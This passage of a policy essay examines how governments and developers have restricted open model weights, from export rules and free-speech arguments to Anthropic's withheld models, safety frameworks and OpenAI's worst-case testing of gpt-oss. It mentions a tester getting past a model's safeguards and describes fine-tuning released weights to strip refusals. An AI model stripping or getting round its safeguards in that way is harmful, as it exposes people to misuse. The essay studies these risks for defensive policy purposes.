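But Commerce wrote the exception and can narrow it, as it did in 2020 for certain gun files. If a file is ready for a 3D printer or machine tool to make the frame of a firearm, posting it online does not free it from export control. Weights are similar in that a machine can use them directly and people can hardly read them. The government therefore has a precedent for controlling weights that are already public.

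### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department issued its AI diffusion rule. The rule mostly limited exports of advanced chips, but it also put model weights on the export control list for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model trained with the most computation at the time, had used about 3.8 × 10^25, well below the threshold.

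The rule contained three exemptions that favoured open weights:

- Published weights needed no licence, however much computation had gone into them.
- A closed model needed no licence if it was less capable than the best open-weight model. Commerce reasoned that nobody would bother to steal weights that were worse than the free ones.
- Models that someone had built from published weights were exempt if the extra training was small enough.

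The US Department of Commerce wrote that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights "currently outweigh the risks". This judgment applied only to the present, so a later administration could decide otherwise.

The exemption for weaker closed models makes sense in terms of marginal risk. But it would have let open-weight developers, including foreign ones, decide how far the American control reached, because each better open release would have exempted more closed models. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 has the same feature.

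None of this took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it. Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The administration gave up the only control-list category that Commerce had written for model weights.

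### From monitoring to encouragement

At Biden's request, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, had already studied whether to restrict open weights. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, came out in July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models then available or to rule out ever needing restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act if a model crossed them.

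NTIA was right to ask about marginal risk, but its advice to watch and wait has an obvious weakness, because officials who find that a published model is too dangerous cannot recall it. The advice works better if officials test closed models and assume that an open-weight model will match them within several months. That gives officials some time to prepare, though perhaps not enough to pass a law.

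The Trump administration was more enthusiastic. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards for business and research. It left developers to choose between an open and a closed release, and told agencies to support open models, for example by helping start-ups and universities get computing power. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as reported in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

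The Biden and Trump administrations agreed on little else about AI, but both left published weights largely unrestricted. Biden's officials thought the benefits outweighed the risks for the time being, while Trump's also saw open models as a way to compete with China. The goal of competing with China is harder to abandon if the risks grow, because a government that wants the world to build on American weights needs American companies to keep publishing them.

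Licensing publication only in part would also have been difficult, because an exporter who needs a licence has to know who the customer is. Just Security has argued that requiring customer checks for open models would destroy the open access that makes them useful, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

### Are weights speech?

Opponents of restrictions often rely on the Bernstein case about encryption source code. If publishing weights is speech too, making a developer get a licence first is a prior restraint. The Abundance Institute told NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models. Mozilla and other groups similarly warned NTIA about export controls.

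Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that Bernstein's supporters read too much into the case. The panel protected source code because people write it partly for other people to read, and it expressly declined to rule on object code, the version that a computer runs. A programmer can read a small model's source code and see how it works. Weights, however, are mainly meant to make a computer do something, and even an expert who looks at them sees only a long list of numbers.

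Conveying information about the model isn't enough to make weights speech, because everything conveys information about itself. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech.

Rozenshtein, also a law professor, allows some exceptions. A ban might violate the rights of people who want to use a model, though most of them can use a closed one through its developer's service. Somebody might also publish weights to protest regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

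Another Lawfare article takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that language models have a good claim to the strictest First Amendment protection because they are models of expressive activity. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a model can produce opinions that its developers and users all reject, so its output is poorly described as one person's message to another.

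Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for the weights themselves, since a printing press also produces expression without being expression. But restricting a tool for producing speech can still be unconstitutional. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case courts require them.

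This uncertainty gives American officials a reason to avoid a direct ban on publication. It probably isn't their main reason, since NTIA and the diffusion rule both also relied on a comparison of risks and benefits. And the First Amendment doesn't apply in the EU or China, where officials made similar exemptions.

### The European exemption and its limits

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers who offer general-purpose models in Europe. Those who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about its design and use, do not have to keep detailed technical documents for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

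The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are free. Llama 3.1 405B is well above this threshold, but the more capable DeepSeek-V3 falls below it because it took far less computation to train. The European Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk for other reasons, but officials have to notice the model in time for this to help.

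The exemption also depends on licence terms. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence is not open source if it requires some commercial users to negotiate separately, so Kimi K3 would probably not qualify whatever its size.

The Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An open-weight developer that receives such an order can do little more than take down its own download page. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that existing rules are poorly equipped for this problem. The European rules can still help before publication, because a developer that has to test for serious risks may find a reason to wait. This only works if the developer cares about the European market.

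### China's draft controls

China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering AI services to the public, and more than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). These rules cover services offered in China, but they give the government no control over what people in other countries do with downloaded weights.

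In September 2026 Sharma noted reports that Beijing was considering export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

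The exemption covers models that are already public, but it may not cover new ones. If China requires even a simplified licence before a company publishes new weights, officials could refuse or delay the licence, a power no American agency routinely has. ChinaTalk reports that, until the ministry issues a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Whatever registration involves, it did not prevent Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

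The draft also leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. In June the United States had restricted that kind of access.

### The order to Anthropic

An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked American companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. Participation was voluntary, and the order stated that it created no licensing requirement. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic gave officials a preview and worked with them on the risks.

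On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which customers were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. It had sent such letters to chip companies fairly regularly, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

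The two sides disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks considered the result a serious cyber danger. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable removed very little marginal risk. Outsiders could not check because neither side published the evidence. Some people suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out, because the two were also in a separate dispute.

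#### Was access an export?

Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. A Fable customer sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code.

Harvard Law Review therefore doubts that Commerce had the authority it claimed. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that customers might extract some of the technology by training a rival model on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. However, its own rules do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner as a release, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised similar objections.

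Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal basis, but that export law suits weights much better than access to a running model. Commerce had applied it to access to a model whose weights had never left Anthropic's control. But the law doesn't cover weights that anyone can download, because it exempts published information.

#### How it ended

The Commerce Department first allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June, the department told the company that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers regained access to the models the next day.

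OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. That seems fair, because a company that had watched Anthropic lose its best models overnight would think carefully before refusing a request, even if the framework was formally voluntary.

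### The comparison with PGP

Many people compared these controls with the government's attempt to stop the spread of PGP, the free encryption program. In both cases officials used export law to restrict something that existed only as digital information, and foreigners could use alternatives.

PGP is a poor comparison for Fable and Mythos. Zimmermann could not have withdrawn PGP, because people all over the world had copies. Anthropic had kept the weights, so one letter was enough to end everyone's access. The company was in much the same position as the software companies that obeyed the encryption rules in the 1990s.

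Published weights are much more like PGP. Even if the Commerce Department had sent Moonshot a letter the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Moonshot had wanted to obey, it could not have retrieved the copies people had already downloaded.

Even PGP differs from Kimi K3 in two ways. Printing PGP's source code as a book helped to protect it, but nobody could sensibly do that with K3's weights. At one printed character per byte and 3,000 characters a page, the 1.56 terabytes would fill more than 500 million pages, and no reader would learn anything from them. PGP also ran on an ordinary home computer, whereas K3 needs expensive machines that most people have to rent. A government could put pressure on the companies that rent out these machines, at least those within its reach.

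The exception covers weights only once they are public, so Commerce could try sending an American company an "is informed" letter before it publishes. Intervening then would be most effective, but the free-speech argument would also be strongest, because the government would be stopping a publication in advance. An American letter would not work on a Chinese company before or after publication.

The June order may also have helped open-weight developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the following day and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. They see both releases as a direct response to the order. Such models take longer than a day or two to build, so the order can only have affected when they were released and how they were advertised. But a foreign company that had just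 lost access to Fable had a good reason to want weights it could keep. The encryption controls had given foreign customers a similar reason to avoid American products.

### The House report on Chinese models

By autumn 2026 policymakers in Washington were worried about Americans using Chinese weights. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their staff had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. All three were using Chinese open-weight models in some way.

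The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed models. The committee conceded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers wanted. It also accused Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and described the free release of weights as part of a state strategy to make other countries dependent on China.

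The chairmen compared this with Huawei, the Chinese company whose cheap network equipment American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment. According to the report, models could be a worse problem because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, whose buyers may never learn where the model came from.

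The point about tracing models is a good one, but the comparison with Huawei is weaker in other respects. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines does not need the developer's permission to keep using it, and can often switch to another model with some months of work. Sharma thinks lasting dependence is more likely to come from everything around the weights, such as chips, cloud services and trained engineers, and from waiting for the supplier's next model.

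The report's twelve recommendations include an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" that lists which models a product contains. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They did not propose a nationwide ban on using Chinese models.

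### What a ban on use could do

Congress and the administration had already restricted the government's own use of DeepSeek's models. A December 2025 defence law gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove them from its systems. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) by the House Select Committee on China.

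The administration had considered going further that summer, after Kimi K3 came out. More than 230 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had still not added Chinese developers to the Entity List over distillation.

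| Measure | Status | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in government systems | In force for DeepSeek | All private use |
| Ban in federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure | Proposed in the House report | Other companies, and products whose Chinese origin nobody has recorded |
| Liability for companies that host Chinese models | Considered in summer 2026 | Hosts abroad, and anyone with suitable machines |
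| Entity List | Z.ai listed, others considered | Downloads of published weights |
| Ban on downloading | Possibly unlawful, according to Sharma | Existing copies, and people willing to break the law |

The Entity List mainly restricts what people may send to a company, not what they may get from it. Some news reports suggested that adding a company to the list would cut Americans off from its models. But Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans could still download GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which it published after being listed.

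A ban would help more against some dangers than others. The House report warned that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss. If a hidden flaw could disrupt a power company or leak government data, banning the models' use by power companies and government contractors would help a good deal, because these companies have reason to obey the law and the government can inspect them. A ban would also take some American customers away from Chinese developers and create demand for American models like Amazon's Ergo.

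The report also described a danger that a ban on use would hardly reduce. It cited an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Federal contracting rules will not deter criminals who want that ability, and American law may not apply to those outside the United States. The encryption controls worked mainly through ordinary companies, but these companies are the likely victims of AI misuse, and a ban could leave them without a cheap model for finding their own weaknesses.

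*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) instead proposes requiring safety tests for every model, regardless of origin. This avoids treating an American model as safe because it is American. But the United States cannot make a company in China submit a model for testing before publishing it, so for Chinese weights the requirement would have to fall on American companies that host or sell them.

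Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints, the most promising of which come before publication. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that Chinese developers rely on smuggled American chips, data centres abroad and distillation from American models. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access, which Chinese companies had used to get around the chip controls. If such measures work, they may weaken or delay the next Chinese model, but they do not affect the weights that people already have.

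## Where did restraint take hold in AI?

Governments mostly let developers decide what to publish, and some developers showed restraint. The companies with the strongest models kept the weights private and sold access. A few developers who gave their models away first tested them for misuse or left dangerous material out of the training data. Biologists who built AI tools could draw on an older tradition of caution.

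### GPT-3 and structured access

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outsiders in June 2020, it ran the model on its own machines and let approved customers send text to it. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for doing this instead of publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research. Few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves, so a hosted service would reach more small businesses. OpenAI could also restrict access later if a use proved harmful.

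The size of the models explains why OpenAI offered a service but not why it withheld the weights, since it could have offered the service and released the weights too. The remaining reasons are money and concern about misuse, and OpenAI listed money first.

OpenAI did control how customers used GPT-3, however. Before launching a product built on the model, they had to pass a review that covered who would use the product and how they might abuse it. OpenAI worried most about products that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. It also cut off customers who used the model for spam, harassment or deception, which it could not do to anyone who had downloaded GPT-2.

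*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and explained why it might work better than withholding parts of a result. A model's weights are information that people can copy, but also a tool they can use. Publication restraint usually means treating a result as information and deciding which parts to hold back. That works for facts such as medical records, which a doctor can share in part, but it works badly for knowledge of how to do something, because anyone who knows enough to use a technology well usually knows enough to misuse it.

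Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published in 2019. They worried about offensive replies, so they left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot could not reply without that code, but users who found a substitute online could run it with no restrictions.

A developer who keeps the weights can let others use a model without giving them the information it contains. Shevlane calls this structured access and thinks it requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop customers from retraining the model or building a copy without the restrictions. By this standard, the staged release of GPT-2 was not structured access, because OpenAI only chose which files to publish and could not control what people did with them.

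One objection to structured access is that it gives developers a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that publishing weights shares this power less widely than people assume, because each user gains the freedom to do as they like with the model but no influence over what others do with it. To share that influence, a government or an independent body would have to take part in decisions about access. Shevlane also suggests a common hosting organisation that could vet users for many developers, including university groups that could not afford a service of their own.

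This is a good answer to people who want a collective say in how AI is used. It is less help to customers who fear losing access, which happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. And developers still make most of these decisions themselves.

Researchers also lose access when a model is closed. In 2020 OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme and admitted very few at first. It gave priority to research on fairness and representation, so scientists with other interests had to wait or use a weaker model. Shevlane thought that outsiders could study a closed model by sending their tests to the developer, who would run them and return the results.

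### Safety reasons and commercial ones

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all came to offer their best models without releasing the weights. A company that wants to charge for a model has to keep the weights whether or not it worries about misuse, so this choice alone is weak evidence of restraint.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld information as well as weights. It did not disclose the model's size, training data, computing power or training method in its technical report, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. According to Kahn (2023), who interviewed several of the company's researchers for *Fortune*, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever said the secrecy was primarily due to "a competitive environment". He said safety would become an important reason later, when models could easily do serious harm.

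Fortune (2023) also quoted Sutskever as saying that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research openly, given how powerful AI might become. He may well have believed this, but by his own account the main reason OpenAI published less in 2023 was that rivals might copy GPT-4. OpenAI's Charter had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

The controls can be useful even if the motive for them is commercial. In its comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt hackers backed by several states who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. OpenAI had an interest in telling this story, but the point is sound. It was stronger in early 2024, though, because the hackers could not then download anything as good as GPT-4. By 2026 an expelled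 customer could download a much better model.

Another argument for keeping control is that developers are bad at predicting misuse. After about two years of selling access to GPT-3 and its successors, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. A developer that hosts its model can change its rules when this happens.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

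In September 2023, companies began to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they would test for and what they would do if they found them. OpenAI's framework rated models from Low to Critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. The company promised not to deploy a model rated High or Critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium.

In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which Britain and South Korea had arranged. They promised to publish frameworks of this kind and, according to the UK government's summary, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The commitments were voluntary. Four more companies had joined by February 2025, including Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, according to MLex (2025).

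Several developers of open-weight models signed, but few of them had published a framework by the time METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, released its review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Developer of open-weight models | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework published by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | May 2024 | Yes |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | Yes |
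| Mistral | May 2024 | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) | May 2024 | No |
| Zhipu, now Z.ai | May 2024 | No |
| MiniMax and 01.AI | February 2025 | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot | No | No |

METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, all of which had signed. The other eight signatories had none, and at least five of them were known for publishing weights. Meta and Nvidia also publish weights but wrote frameworks, so publishing weights can't be the whole explanation. Size can't be either, because Magic, a small start-up, wrote one. But a framework is awkward for a company whose main product is a free download, because the company has to say in advance when it would withhold that product.

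Signing was also a poor predictor of what companies did later. Z.ai had no framework on METR's list, but in August 2026 it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. DeepSeek never signed, but its December 2026 policy sets conditions specifically for publishing weights.

### When Meta would not release a model

Meta was the most important signatory for open weights because in 2024 its models were the best anyone could download. In its first framework, Meta (2025) defined three levels of risk for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons.

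- **Critical.** The model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could lead to catastrophe, and Meta could not prevent this. Meta would stop developing it.
- **High.** The model would help significantly with such a scenario without making it possible. Meta would not release it, and only a core research team would have access.
- **Moderate.** The model would not help significantly. Meta could release it.

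Meta published a rule about when not to release a model, but wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly. The rule also left Meta a lot of latitude. Meta conceded that nobody could yet measure precisely how much a model helps an attacker, so senior managers would make the final judgment. The rule considered only outcomes that nobody could already bring about with "existing tools and resources". If those tools included other companies' models, a careless competitor could make it easier for Meta to release a model under the rule by publishing first.

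Meta revised the framework in April 2026, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, closes that gap by using as its baseline what people could do with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. Meta could therefore no longer use a rival's dangerous model to justify its own. DeepSeek's policy lacks this protection because it compares each model with whatever is already available.

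The revision also replaced the instruction for high-risk models, "do not release", with "deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old framework also told staff to try to reduce the risk to moderate, and the new one still forbids deployment until they have. Meta (2026) reported in July that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the high-risk level before mitigation, and released it after adding safeguards that it judged sufficient.

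It is harder to decide which safeguards count when people can download the model and remove its refusals and filters. Meta now says that its tests for an open-weight release must account for users who train the model further, and that it will train such a model on dangerous tasks itself to estimate the worst case. A model could therefore be acceptable to offer as a service but not to release for download.

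That would be a respectable reason for keeping a model closed, but it may not be why Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed that April. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Muse Spark was even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold, since only selected partners could use it outside Meta's own products. If Meta had been worried only about people altering the weights, it could have sold access to everyone.

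### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case of a company restricting a product because of a specific danger came the day before Muse Spark. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable one. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic committed up to $100 million of free use, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

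This combined structured access with the older custom of telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It described some that the makers had already fixed. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Once a fix exists and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the details in April.

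The model's limited release reminded some people of 2019. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* said that promoting a danger while giving the model to only a few chosen parties came "right out of OpenAI's early playbook", but allowed that the caution might be justified. Willison, an independent programmer who did not get access, found the risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

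Willison seems right, because Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2. OpenAI had worried about propaganda that nobody had yet produced, while Anthropic could point to flaws in widely used software that the software's maintainers could check.

It is harder to say how much Anthropic gave up. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, it had a product that customers would have paid for. But once the free credits ran out, participants were to pay about three times as much per token as Anthropic later charged for Claude Mythos 5.2. At that price, the model might not have sold widely at first.

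Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, and Z.ai's newest model had them by September. The limited release therefore gave defenders about five months. That is useful for fixing known flaws in a browser, which updates itself, but much less useful for fixing old hospital equipment.

#### From restricting a model to restricting some of its uses

Anthropic did not keep the whole model from the public for long. In June it released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that blocked or limited help in risky areas. By version 5.2, Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone can buy the Fable version, but Mythos is only for organisations that have passed a check of their work in cybersecurity or the life sciences. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

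The restriction makes little difference to most users. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes such differences to tasks where the safeguards intervene. A developer that publishes weights can't offer two versions of one model this way, because people could strip the safeguards from the public version and get something close to the restricted one.

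If Fable's safeguards fail, Anthropic can still change them or withdraw the model.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI could not rely on later corrections when it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers had usually estimated the danger of an open-weight model by checking how often it refused harmful requests, but this is little help in predicting what happens after someone retrains it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained private copies of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and millions of dollars of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

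They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. The altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it performed about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do with open-weight models in biology, but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to release the model.

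The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss. The researchers had not given DeepSeek's, Moonshot's and Alibaba's models the same hostile training, so those models could probably have been made more dangerous than their scores indicated.

The tests show only what OpenAI could get out of gpt-oss in 2025, but people will keep their copies for years and may find better ways to use them. o3 was also a somewhat convenient model to compare it with. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so its own models had passed the level that gpt-oss was supposed to stay below.

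Still, this procedure was better than the one OpenAI used for GPT-2, because OpenAI now had a published threshold and measured the altered model against it. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline and kept the altered weights private.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

OpenAI filtered harmful material, particularly on biological weapons, out of the training data for gpt-oss, and roughly halved the amount it used from several other biology datasets. Leaving material out of training makes it harder for a model to reproduce, and this protection remains when somebody copies the weights.

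Halving the biology data seems to have achieved little. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they removed the refusals from both, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. The researchers wrote that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". This may be because half of a very large collection still contains most of the important facts, many of them more than once.

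*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported more encouraging results from language models trained from scratch on data without dual-use biology. Teaching these models the missing material later was much harder than teaching it to models protected by other methods, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. So filtering may keep expert knowledge out of a model without stopping it from helping someone who already has the right documents.

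The models in that research were also small, and it is unclear how well the method would work on frontier models, which may be able to work out some of what was filtered from their training data. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can remove papers on particular viruses and still have a good general assistant, but hacking depends mostly on understanding programs, and few customers would want a model that lacked that understanding.

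### Biology

Developers of AI for biology had more practice with these questions. Many of them work in a field where scientists had already argued over the H5N1 papers and gain-of-function research, and where funders and journals expect scientists to think about misuse.

Evo 2 is a model trained on genomes, much as a language model is trained on text. Its developers, led by the Arc Institute in California, published it in February 2025 with its weights, code and training data. But the training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers reported that this made the model perform badly on those viruses, as they had intended. It remained useful for studying human genes, bacteria and much else.

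This is unusual because the developers practised restraint and still released the weights. But the protection has the same weakness as other filtering. The missing genomes are in public databases, so someone with enough skill and computing power could train Evo 2 on them. The exclusion makes misuse harder for people who would have used the model as downloaded.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. Shevlane cited this screening as an example of structured access outside AI, because the customer gets a service and the company keeps control of the machine. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could produce variants of harmful proteins that some of the software missed. They told the software's makers before they told the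 public, and most of the makers improved their products.

The published paper explains the finding but leaves out the most sensitive data and code. A scientist who needs them can apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation that checks who the applicant is and what the material is for. In 2012 the NSABB wanted a very similar arrangement for the bird flu papers, but the plan stalled partly because nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. The protein researchers and *Science* arranged such a system before publication.

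The arrangement still relies on trust, because approved applicants receive the files themselves. Meta shared its LLaMA weights on similar terms, and they leaked. But far fewer people are interested in the protein data, and a biosecurity specialist who leaked it would gain little and risk their career.

### What these cases have in common

In most of these cases, the developer could hold back the dangerous part and still provide something valuable. Evo 2 is useful without animal viruses in its training data, readers of *Science* can learn about the flaw without seeing the files, and Fable's customers can do most of their work without help with hacking. The dangerous part of a general open-weight model is much harder to separate, because the knowledge that makes the model good at programming also makes it better at hacking. People who download the model may also be able to remove safeguards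 added after training.

The developers who showed restraint also kept most of their reward. OpenAI earned money from GPT-3 because it kept the weights. The protein researchers still published in a leading journal, an opportunity Fouchier and Kawaoka had feared losing. Moonshot or DeepSeek would lose far more by withholding the weights of its best model, because releasing them is much of what distinguishes it from its competitors.

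Outsiders could usually also apply to someone for access. OpenAI reviewed products, Anthropic checks security teams, and a non-profit organisation handles requests for the protein data. This makes a refusal easier to defend, because people with a good reason can still get access. Someone who publishes weights for everyone has no applicants to assess.

gpt-oss fits this pattern least well, since OpenAI published the whole model to anyone who wanted it. But OpenAI earned its living from closed models and could have cancelled the release without much damage to its business. It also had stronger models of its own to compare gpt-oss with. A company that depends on publishing its best model can run the same tests, and Z.ai's two-week delay shows that it can act on what it finds. It would be under much more pressure to find that the model was safe.

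## Has the spread of open weights caused the harm that was feared?

By late 2026 there was good evidence that criminals were using open-weight models to attack computer systems, but nobody had publicly traced a catastrophe to one. It is much harder to say how much of the harm would have happened without these models, or how much harm they prevented.

### Who gains from a publication

In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe proposed comparing how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people who want to stop them. Their framework is still a good way to approach this question.

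Publication most helps attackers who can use a result but could not have found it themselves. Who they are depends on what the researcher publishes, as Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out. A new idea mostly helps very skilled people who had come close to finding it. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper. Weights help people who could not afford to train the model, so a release helps more people as training gets more expensive.

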